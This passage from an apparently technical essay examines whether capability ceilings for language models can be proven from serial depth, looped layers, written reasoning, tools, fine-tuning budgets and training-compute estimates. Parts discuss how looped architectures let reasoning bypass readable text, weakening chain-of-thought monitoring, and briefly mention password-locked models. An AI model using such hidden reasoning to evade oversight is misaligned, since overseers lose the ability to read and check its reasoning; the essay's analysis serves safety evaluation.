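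The clearest candidates for tasks too deep for a single forward pass are artificial. For example, cryptographers assume that there is no shortcut for applying certain scrambling functions thousands of times in a row. If they are right, Gemma 3 1B cannot apply such a function 5,000 times in one forward pass, whatever its weights. Nobody has a similar argument for designing a pathogen or finding a software flaw, and it is not obvious that either requires one long chain of steps rather than many short chains run in parallel.

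The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving therefore doubts that such bounds are very useful. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Irving asked experts on circuit complexity, who agreed that a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post assumes this means hundreds of layers, since existing models perform more than a hundred operations in sequence.

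*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) calculates that 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, are enough to solve hard problems of the same general type as the A₅ problem for strings of up to 440,000 symbols. They are also enough to work out which points are connected in a network of up to 2.1 billion points, and few prompts are long enough for either limit to matter.

Fabien Roger, who also worked on the password-locked models, proposed a much higher limit than Irving would. Under his proposal, a model relies primarily on text if no unreadable path in producing an answer exceeds 100,000 operations. Roger counts operations more coarsely than the counts above do. He puts a pass through GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so a model could make about 250 such passes between readable tokens and still qualify.

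The forum post calls Irving's view plausible and cites an experiment on how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. In that experiment, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of task length. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would increase task length sixfold. The post, written by someone involved in the experiment, expresses limited confidence in the figure because other differences between the models may have affected it.

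Sheffield and colleagues have the more modest aim of comparing architectures by depth, so Irving's objection largely doesn't apply to their work. A model that reasons in hidden vectors for a thousand steps is a thousand times as deep as one that writes a token after each pass. This comparison can be informative even if neither model's depth rules out any task.

For inability arguments, though, Irving seems to be right. Trained models usually fail long before they run out of depth, as the Qwen3 models did on lists of only four rotations. That limit came from their training, and counting their steps would not have revealed it.

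### Looped layers and the dispute over Astra

A looped transformer passes data through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so its total depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. For example, running 32 layers twice gives the depth of a 64-layer model with the weights of a 32-layer one. Someone who inspects the weights can count the layers but can't tell how many times the software will run them.

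In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used this design in its upcoming model Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

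OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

This answered the fear that Astra might reason in hidden vectors for thousands of steps. It did not reveal Astra's depth, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret architectures compare them with a public one instead. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would have taken more than three years.

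Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's definition, pointed out that the number of loops might be adjustable. Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI currently ran the model with few loops but could easily run it with many more. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing was already above the trend, and whether the new design would make it natural to scale up depth in future models.

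According to the forum post, a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of equal depth. If anything, 32 layers used twice should be slightly more constrained than 64 different layers. But developers could train a looped model cheaply with a few loops and then run it with more, whereas they can't add layers to an ordinary model when they run it.

The evidence is mixed on whether running more loops makes a model more capable. The post includes a literature survey that an AI model compiled. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. In other experiments, performance became unpredictable when models ran more loops than they had in training. The largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops. Raising the number of loops may therefore do little for many models, but an upper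 bound on capabilities has to cover the highest number that any permitted user can choose. If the conditions do not limit the number of loops, there is no bound on depth.

Limiting the loops for each token may still not limit the serial depth of a whole answer. Sheffield and colleagues note that the paper that introduced Huginn also proposed a memory-saving variant in which different loops share stored results. The first loop for a new token can then read what the last loop produced for an earlier token. Hidden information can therefore return from the end of the computation to the start without passing through text, and the depth grows with the number of tokens. Pachocki did not specify whether the statement covered one token or a whole answer, and OpenAI has not released enough about Astra's design to settle the question. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture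 on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on such matters, though outsiders would still need a way to check it.

Even the bound of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B, which covers every possible setting of the weights, holds only if the data go through each layer once. Someone with a copy of the weights could rewrite the software to loop some of the layers, then fine-tune the model to use the extra passes.

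## How written reasoning, tools and further training raise the limits

A language model without looped layers can still gain serial depth by writing tokens, because each token becomes input to the next forward pass. Writing 1,000 tokens before answering raises the bound on Gemma 3 1B's serial depth about a thousandfold, as much as a thousand hidden reasoning steps would.

### How much each written token adds

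The A₅ problem shows why writing helps. If a model writes down each intermediate result, each pass only has to combine the latest result with the next rearrangement, which takes a fixed amount of work however long the list is. One token from a vocabulary of 262,000 can carry only 18 bits from one pass to the next, but that is more than enough to identify one of 60 rearrangements.

Complexity theorists study which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of the answer in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the current results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

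| Written tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including A₅, but none that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can solve |

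P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of that length is only a power of *n*, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel. For each chain, the circuit checks whether the model would have written each token given the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. This procedure has constant depth. For real models, though, the number of chains can be enormous. Fifteen tokens from Gemma's vocabulary can form about 10⁸¹ chains, so the theorem doesn't imply that fifteen written tokens are useless in practice.

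To show that longer chains cover all of P, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up the past movements, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads off the symbol it wrote then.

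The converse is easier to prove. A transformer that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* runs *n* + *t* passes, and each pass compares its position with at most *n* + *t* others. The total work is therefore roughly (*n* + *t*)². If *t* grows as a fixed power of *n*, the total work does too.

The construction needs specially chosen weights, a slightly modified normalisation step and an idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it does not show a transformer can learn to use its written steps this well. Their limits on what transformers can do need none of these assumptions and also hold for trained models.

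Being confined to P is a weak restriction, but it excludes some problems if, as is widely conjectured, P does not equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. In that case, no chain whose length is a fixed power of *n* can solve every instance of 3-SAT, the version of *k*-SAT with three variables per condition.

Counting operations gives a firmer limit for a particular model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight, so Gemma 3 1B uses less than 10¹⁴ operations to fill its whole context. If it had to find a random 56-bit key by trial and error, it could test less than 1% of the 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, even at one operation per key. This limit holds for all prompts and all weights, but only within a single context and only if no method is faster than trial and error.

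### A fixed model as a universal computer

A language model with no storage outside its context can be in only finitely many states, so it is weaker in principle than a computer with unlimited memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this restriction for Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, without changing its weights.

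A short program connected the model to an external memory. In each cycle, the program fetched a prompt from the memory, filled in a stored value, ran the model and saved whatever values the output assigned, including the name of the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote the prompts so that the cycle imitated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. This machine has 15 states and two symbols, so only 29 prompts can arise. The model gave the right output for all 29 when it always chose the most likely token.

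Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, dispensed with the program that interpreted the outputs. Their model read a long text through a moving window, and each output went to the end of the text, to be read when the window got there. One system prompt was enough to make Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of a universal system correctly. The method is extraordinarily slow. On a tape of *n* symbols, moving one place to the right takes

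$$n(n-1)^2 + n + 1$$

outputs, or 980,201 for a tape of 100 symbols. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a related result about a specially designed network. A single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

If *C* allows unlimited memory, time and prompts, these results rule out any upper bound on a purely computational task. But they depend very little on what the model knows. In the Flan-U-PaLM experiment, the model only had to apply 29 rules, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. The ability to do a particular task came from the program on the tape. To find software flaws this way, someone would first need a program that finds them, and could then run it much faster without the language model.

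The same applies to prompts. A suitable prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it, and if it contains the whole method, the person who wrote it already had the skill. Limiting the length of prompts would not exclude such cases, because Gemma's full context can hold about 590,000 bits, enough for a sizeable program. An argument that a model is unable to do something also needs some limit on the expertise and effort that go into the prompt.

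Running reliably is a separate difficulty. One wrong output can ruin everything that follows. If each step independently succeeds with probability 1 − ε, a run of *T* steps succeeds with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If each step is 99.99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 37% for 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% for 100,000. Schuurmans avoided this problem by checking every prompt that could occur, which is impossible for most tasks. The check also assumes that the same prompt always produces the same output, and Feng and Stiller found a case in which running prompts in groups changed the result. Some other models failed altogether, and Flan-U-PaLM was brittle. Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so the prompts used only "if" and "then".

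### Minimum lengths for written reasoning

Users have limited time and money, so a proof that a task needs many tokens of written reasoning could still give a useful bound. Several such proofs exist, but each relies on a simplified model of the transformer.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called *k*-hop lookup. Take the string

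b a e b c a b e b d e a

and start at the final *a*. The first hop goes back to the previous *a* and reads the letter after it, which is *b*. The second hop goes from this *b* to the one before it and again reads the next letter, which is *c*. The answer to the two-hop question is therefore *c*.

They proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written tokens to make *k* hops through a text of length *N*, unless it is wide enough that

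$$mHp \ge c\,\frac{N}{k^6}$$

where *m* is the number of values at each position, *H* the number of attention heads (separate attention units in the layer), *p* the number of bits per value and *c* an unspecified constant. The exception covers almost every realistic case. With 1,150 values of 16 bits and only one head, the left side is already about 18,000. If *c* were 1, the text would have to be longer than 18 billion tokens before the theorem required ten written tokens for ten hops.

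Extra layers remove the need for written tokens much more efficiently. Sanford and colleagues constructed transformers that make *k* hops without writing anything, using $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. As with the rearrangements, the layers combine short chains of hops into longer ones, so each extra layer doubles the number of hops. Small trained models followed this pattern closely, with four layers handling up to 4 hops, five up to 8 and six up to 16. With 26 layers, the construction covers more hops than could fit into Gemma's context. It allows any computation at each position, which real layers cannot match, but the one-layer bound clearly doesn't limit a model as deep as Gemma.

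Bounds for models with many layers usually assume restricted attention instead. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attention head attends to exactly one earlier position. Under this assumption, the number of tokens a model must write to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s grows at least in proportion to the string's length. The same holds for finding the median of a list and computing the middle digit of a product.

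The proof fixes part of the input so that every attention head attends to that part. Each internal value then depends on only a few of the remaining input positions. If the chain is too short, fixing a few more positions determines every written token and the answer, while much of the input can still vary. But flipping any one of the remaining bits changes whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s, so the answer must be wrong for some strings.

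The content of a model's written reasoning matters as well as its length. Amiri and colleagues proved that a chain of identical filler tokens would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the string's length to solve the odd-or-even problem. They also found a method for multiplying two *N*-digit numbers that needs a number of tokens proportional to *N* log *N*, while the method taught in schools needs about *N*².

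Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, instead limit how much information can move through the text. Wherever the text is split in two, one forward pass can carry only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individually chosen tokens from the earlier part to the later part. They found pairs of inputs that have different answers but send the same information across the split at every step. A model with too short a chain of thought would write the same reasoning for both inputs and get one of them wrong.

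Three tasks need a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input:

- deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s
- finding two numbers in a list that combine with the last one to give a multiple of a fixed number
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

Following a chain of *k* pointers through a list needs no more than *k* tokens, even if the list is much longer.

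A single majority gate can compare the number of 1s in an input with the number of 0s, and a transformer with enough precision can do it in one pass by averaging. The linear bound therefore applies only to transformers that move little information in each pass, not to the transformer architecture in general. Whether trained models move so little information is an empirical question.

Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the three tasks at sizes up to 101, with 500 examples of each size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size. When the model had to reason visibly in exactly 50 or 100 words, it did worse on the larger examples of the matching and path problems, but 200 words were enough. It did badly at comparing 1s with 0s in visible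 text even though it had enough tokens, often because it refused to count one item at a time or jumped to a wrong total.

These results fit the theory, but they concern one way of training and prompting a model. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention allows much shorter chains that models can learn. Even if it doesn't, a linear bound only requires thousands of written tokens for an input with thousands of items, which is practical for many users. Proofs that a problem takes a long time on any computer could in principle establish longer minimums, but Tomlinson and colleagues note that hardly any such proofs exist for specific problems in P.

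### Tools and retrieval

The 200 million random keys that are too many for Gemma 3 1B's weights fit easily into a database of 3.2 gigabytes. If the model can search the database, it only has to look up the right entry. The counting argument is still correct, but it now has to include every place from which the system can read. If the weights hold $K_W$ bits, the prompt and software $K_P$, and the database $K_D$, the system can reproduce all of a set of *K* random bits only if

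$$K_W + K_P + K_D \ge K$$

apart from a vanishingly small chance. For a model with access to the web, the sum is so large that the bound rules out very little. It still excludes secrets that are stored nowhere within the system's reach.

Even with the search tool, Gemma can take in at most about 590,000 bits in one context, so it cannot read a large database directly and depends on the tool to select the right parts. The tool may also have limits, such as those Weller and colleagues proved for search with one vector per document.

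A tool that runs code lets a model compute outside its own network, just as a database lets it store information there. Gemma's 4,490 steps per pass don't limit such a program, which can repeat a loop a billion times. The model must still write or find a suitable program and interpret its output. For most skills, no theorem limits how well a network of a given size can do that.

To bound what the whole system can do, an inspector therefore needs the weights and a list of the tools, what they can access and how long they may run. Users can add tools to an openly released model at any time, so for such a model *C* has to include any tool a user could plausibly connect.

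### Learning after the inspection

Retraining does not change the size of the weight file or the single-pass limit that He and colleagues derive, but it can make findings about the current weights out of date. If an inspector establishes that a network contains no knowledge of a certain virus, one night of fine-tuning could add that knowledge.

A small update can add only a limited amount of new information. The original weights, the training program, its random seed and the training data determine the final weights. If everything except the data is fixed, *B* bits of data can lead to at most $2^B$ different results, so the update cannot add more than *B* bits of information from outside. It also cannot add more bits than the weights it changes can hold. An adapter with 500,000 16-bit parameters holds at most 8 million bits. If someone draws 100,000 random 128-bit keys after the original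 training, fine-tuning cannot make the adapter store all 12.8 million bits, provided that the rest of the network stays fixed.

Reinforcement learning usually provides less information per example. A grade of right or wrong contains at most one bit, so 10,000 graded attempts add at most 10,000 bits to what is in the questions.

Unfortunately, we can infer little from this about new skills. A few bits may be enough to switch on a skill that the network already has, as with the password-locked models. Training can also produce a skill with hardly any outside information if it uses enough computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A training budget therefore has to limit computation as well as data.

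With such a budget, the definition of an upper bound becomes

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}(B,F)}\; \max_{u \in C}\; S_T(A(W), u) < s$$

where $\mathcal{A}(B,F)$ contains every training procedure that uses at most *B* bits of outside information and *F* FLOP, and *A*(*W*) is the network that results. The program's own code has to count towards *B*, since otherwise someone could hide the answers in it.

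For Gemma 3 1B, the budget might be 10 million tokens of data, or about 180 million bits, and 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute. That much compute allows around 16 passes over the data and is less than 0.01% of what the original training used. A claim that nobody can bring the model above a certain score within this budget is precise enough to be true or false. The counting argument can sometimes prove such a claim for arbitrary facts. For most skills, the only evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments like those evaluators already run, and a better training method could overturn their results.

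The budget also has to cover learning that doesn't change the weights. A model that keeps notes between sessions can store up to 18 million bits in a million tokens of notes, and inspecting its weights would not reveal any of them.

| Condition | Limit it removes | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, up to *t* tokens | The serial depth of one pass | About *t* times that depth, and total work of roughly (*n* + *t*)² |
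| Unlimited tokens and external memory | Every limit on what is computable in principle | Finding the right program or prompt, errors at each step, and time |
| Database or web search | The storage capacity of the weights | The information in the whole system, and how much the model can read at once |
| Tools that run code | The depth and computation of the network itself | The tools' time and memory, and how well the model uses them |
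| Unlimited further training | Every limit that depends on the present weights | Depth per pass and the size of the weight file |
| Further training within a budget | Limits that depend on the present weights, as far as the budget allows | New information of at most *B* bits, with no general proof for skills |

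## Training compute inferred from the weights

A limit in FLOP can apply to the training a network has already had, as well as to any added later. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so low training compute might seem to support an upper bound on capabilities. An inspector who has only the weights would have to infer the training compute from the weights, and then infer what the model can do from the compute.

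### The missing number of tokens

For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

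An inspector can count *N*, but the file does not record *D*. Suppose two developers train the same 70-billion-weight architecture, one on 1.4 trillion tokens (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) and the other on 15 trillion (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). At 16 bits per weight, both files are 140 gigabytes, although the second run took almost eleven times as much compute. No formula can always recover *D* from the final weights, because a developer could process another trillion tokens with every weight adjustment set to zero and leave the file unchanged.

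Guessing *D* from *N* also works badly. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per weight as the best use of a fixed compute budget, which gives the 1.4 trillion tokens in the example. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 for its own data. But small models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more tokens per weight than either ratio suggests. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) checked 257 models with published figures. The median dense model had about 6,800 training tokens per weight among those with fewer than a billion weights, 1,040 among those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 among those with 10 to 100 billion. For Gemma 3 1B, the Chinchilla ratio would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 100. The ratio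 also varies between models of similar size. According to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), Llama 3 8B had 15 trillion training tokens and OLMo 3 7B had 6 trillion.

In the formula 6*ND*, *N* has to be the number of weights active for each token if the model is a mixture of experts. Huang and colleagues trained some models to feed each token's final internal vector into the input for the next token, which took 20% to 27% more compute per token but added only one matrix to the file. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes expanding a trained model from half a billion weights to a billion. Applying 6*ND* only to the training after the expansion would miss the compute used before it.

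### Weight spectra as a clue

Training changes the statistics of the weights, so an inspector might look there for signs of how long it lasted. The best-known tool for this kind of analysis is WeightWatcher, by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney. A weight matrix *W* stretches its input more in some directions than in others. WeightWatcher calculates the eigenvalues λ of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squares of these stretching factors, and examines how they are distributed. This distribution is called the spectrum. In an untrained network with random weights, it has a sharp upper edge. Training produces a tail of much larger values, which often roughly follows a power law:

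$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

The theory behind WeightWatcher predicts that a smaller α means a better model (*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, 2020). The developers of Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter language model, used the tool to monitor successive versions during training. Their *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives α values between 2 and 6 as typical of well-trained layers.

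These measures are meant to track model quality, which depends on much more than *D*. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 small translation models on between 160,000 and 2.56 million sentence pairs. When only the amount of data varied, several spectral measures almost perfectly ranked the models by translation quality. But when they added models trained with very high learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights larger, the overall trend reversed. An inspector who doesn't know the learning rate can't tell whether an odd spectrum comes from too little data or a badly chosen learning rate.

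There is little evidence from larger language models. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a score from the final layer's eigenvalues, with lower scores indicating better models. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The Pythia models were also all trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them provides no information about *D*. The score followed test error much more closely during the training of two individual Pythia models, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. However, Wilson and colleagues set one of the score's constants using the point of lowest test error, which an inspector could not find from a single file.

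The growth of the weights also depends on the kind of text. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) links it to how well each token predicts the next one. A formula based on this came within 5.7% of the measured scale of the weights on altered versions of one body of text, but it failed on code. Larger weights could therefore result from more text or from a different kind of text. Other features of the spectrum hardly depend on the text. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar patterns in GPT-2-style models that differ in size, language and training data.

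The most direct success so far is with image generators. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, 2024) estimated how many images were used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. They trained 75 reference adapters, each on 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images, and compared the spectrum of each new adapter with those of the reference adapters. This method identified the right number 92% of the time. Smaller sets of images produced larger weight changes, probably because the model overfitted to them faster.

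But the reference adapters came from the same training procedure as the tested adapters. To do the same for a language model's pretraining, an inspector would need reference models with the same architecture and known values of *D*, and training each one could take as much compute as training the original. Salama and colleagues also estimated the number of different images, whereas *D* counts every repetition. Training on the same text four times takes four times as much compute as training on it once.

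### Memorised text and shared ancestry

A model can memorise only so much of the text it processes. Once its storage is full, each additional text leaves a fainter trace. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's prediction errors whether particular passages had been in its training data. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they derived a formula that predicts this test will do no better than chance at 100 or more training tokens per parameter. All three median ratios that Huang and colleagues give for dense models are above that level.

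Passages that a model can recite word for word are also a poor guide to the amount of training data, *D*. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that exact recitation usually requires a text to have appeared several times in training, so it indicates repetition more than total volume. Nikolić's method for estimating a model's size, *N*, from famous texts assumes that size affects recall much more than the length of training does. The better that assumption holds, the less those texts reveal about *D*. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares the weights before and after fine-tuning to find web text similar to what the developer used, which reveals the content of the data but not the amount.

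Ancestry is the best-tested clue to a language model's training compute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, calculated α for every weight matrix and used the pattern across layers as a signature. They matched 128 fine-tuned models to eight possible ancestors and got 126 right. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also reports that a simple spectral measure separates families of models. If the signature matches Llama 3 8B, for example, an inspector can add that model's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining to the estimate of training compute.

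Zhang and colleagues' method always picks an ancestor from its list, so it would give a wrong answer for a model whose ancestor isn't listed, unless the inspector also required a minimum similarity. The method works because fine-tuning barely changes the spectrum. In their three examples of models trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity to the original was 0.99. The signature is therefore almost useless for estimating how much compute went into the later stages of training.

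An upper bound on a model's ability would require evidence of the maximum amount of training it had, but ancestry and memorised text can show only a minimum. To establish a reliable maximum, an inspector needs the developer's records and a way to check them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) both propose such checks, which rely on the developer to supply information about the training run.

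### Compute spent on other models

Even an exact value of *C* for the final training run would leave out some of the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to match the outputs of a stronger teacher, so the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Gemma 3 1B was trained this way, and its 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would be the same however good its teacher was.

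Distillation can also come after pretraining and use very little compute. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or five billion tokens in total, takes 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.03% of the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens. If the solutions come from a model that is much better at mathematics, training on them could improve mathematical ability more than a large part of the original training did.

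Synthetic data, which is text a model writes for use in training, moves compute from the training run to data preparation. If a model with 400 billion weights writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per weight for each token, it uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the whole training run of the 70-billion-weight model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The developer may also discard most of the text and keep only the best, and *D* then counts only the text that was kept.

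In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of attempts at a problem, and the developer may train on only a few of them. 6*ND* omits the compute used to generate the rest and to run the programs or simulations that grade the attempts. Skill can also increase very unevenly with compute, as the sudden gains in multiplication after reinforcement learning showed.

For all three methods, a compute figure based on *N* and *D* underestimates the compute that produced the model. The methods do not affect the counting argument about memory, because knowledge from a teacher takes up space in the weights like any other knowledge.

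### What scaling laws predict

Suppose a trustworthy record gives *N*, *D* and the compute spent on other models. The next step is to infer what the model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships between training and performance, called scaling laws. The standard one is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. *E* is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. (This α is unrelated to the one in WeightWatcher.) The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it processes more data.

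Such laws can be very accurate. Huang and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version to models with 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the loss of a model with 778 million to within 0.3%. They stress that the constants apply only to one family of architectures, one dataset and one training recipe. Loss also falls slowly as training data increases. For one of their 271-million-parameter models, fourteen times as much data lowered the loss by 7%, from 2.39 to 2.21.

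The larger difficulty is that *L* is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model's loss on these tokens falls from 10 (terrible prediction) to 0 (perfect prediction). The average falls by 0.00001. When Huang and colleagues repeated the same training run with different random seeds, the loss varied by at least 30 times that much. A model could therefore gain or lose an entire skill without visibly changing *L*, the quantity that scaling laws predict.

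Scaling laws give some information about broad ability, because models with lower loss tend to do better on most tests. But a skill that contributes little to the loss can still matter a lot for safety, so a ceiling on one dangerous skill would need a separate law for that skill, fitted to models from just below to well above the level of interest. Even then, the fitted curve would describe typical training, and a model trained specifically for the skill could exceed it.

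### Algorithmic progress

The relationship between compute and performance also changes as methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this change for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law to the results of 231 language models on standard collections of text, with each parameter and token becoming more effective over time. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. One of the improvements was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between *N* and *D*, which they calculated cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

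The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only part of the progress, because it leaves out gains from chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining. Their data also end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since then. A safety margin based on their rate alone could therefore be too small.

Running a model can become cheaper even if training does not. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes the same 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP as training one with 70 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens, but the smaller model uses a tenth of the compute per token generated. Cheaper chips and more efficient software lower the cost of running a model further.

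Upper bounds weaken when either training or using a model becomes cheaper. Someone with a fixed budget can build a better model if training costs less, or make more attempts with a model of the same ability if use costs less. If *C*, here again meaning the permitted uses, allows whatever a user can buy for $1,000, a tenfold fall in the cost of use raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000.

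### An expiry date for compute ceilings

A ceiling of the form "no model trained with less than this much compute can do the task" therefore needs an expiry date. Let $C_0$ be the least compute that the task requires with today's methods, and let $C_1$ be the limit in the rule. If the requirement halves every *h* months, the rule holds for

$$t = h \log_2\frac{C_0}{C_1}$$

months. With a tenfold margin between $C_0$ and $C_1$, this gives 27 months for the central estimate of eight months by Ho and colleagues, and 17 to 47 months for their confidence interval. The real period may be much shorter. Nobody knows the least compute that a task requires, only the least that anyone has used so far, and distillation can jump over the trend altogether. Smaller models also keep catching up with larger ones in the way the Densing Law describes.

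The expiry date means something slightly different for one particular file of weights. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning will improve a model that already exists, but better pretraining methods will not. The ceiling on its capabilities expires when those improvements use up the margin. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety argument of this kind with a one-year buffer.

### Compute thresholds in law

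The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act treats such a model as posing a systemic risk and requires its developer to evaluate it and reduce its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds.

Compute works fairly well as a threshold for deciding which models to evaluate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and it is hard to reach 10²⁵ FLOP by accident. Some models above that threshold will be harmless, perhaps because their training went badly, but the only consequence is an unnecessary evaluation.

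An inspector often can't tell from the weights alone whether a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The 70-billion-weight model crosses that line at about 24 trillion tokens, but its file is the same size at 23 trillion as at 25. For very small models, *N* is more informative. A dense model with a billion weights would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, over 100 times as many as Llama 3 8B had, so an inspector can be confident that nobody trained it that long. However, the Act's recitals also count compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, and the size of the file puts no limit on the compute used to generate synthetic data.

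Falling below the threshold does not establish that a model lacks any particular capability. If the compute needed for a given performance has halved every eight months since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP then would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026. That is less than the 70-billion-weight model needs to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. The ends of the confidence interval give 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both well below the threshold.

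The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology advances. Lowering it would bring more models under scrutiny, including many too weak to need it. Raising it would save effort on models that have become ordinary, but would exempt some that are more capable than any model above the threshold in 2023. Either way, a developer could not use a figure below the threshold as a premise in an inability argument, because the threshold determines when a model comes under scrutiny and is not an estimate of the least compute that a dangerous skill requires.

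## Looking inside a large model for missing knowledge and skills

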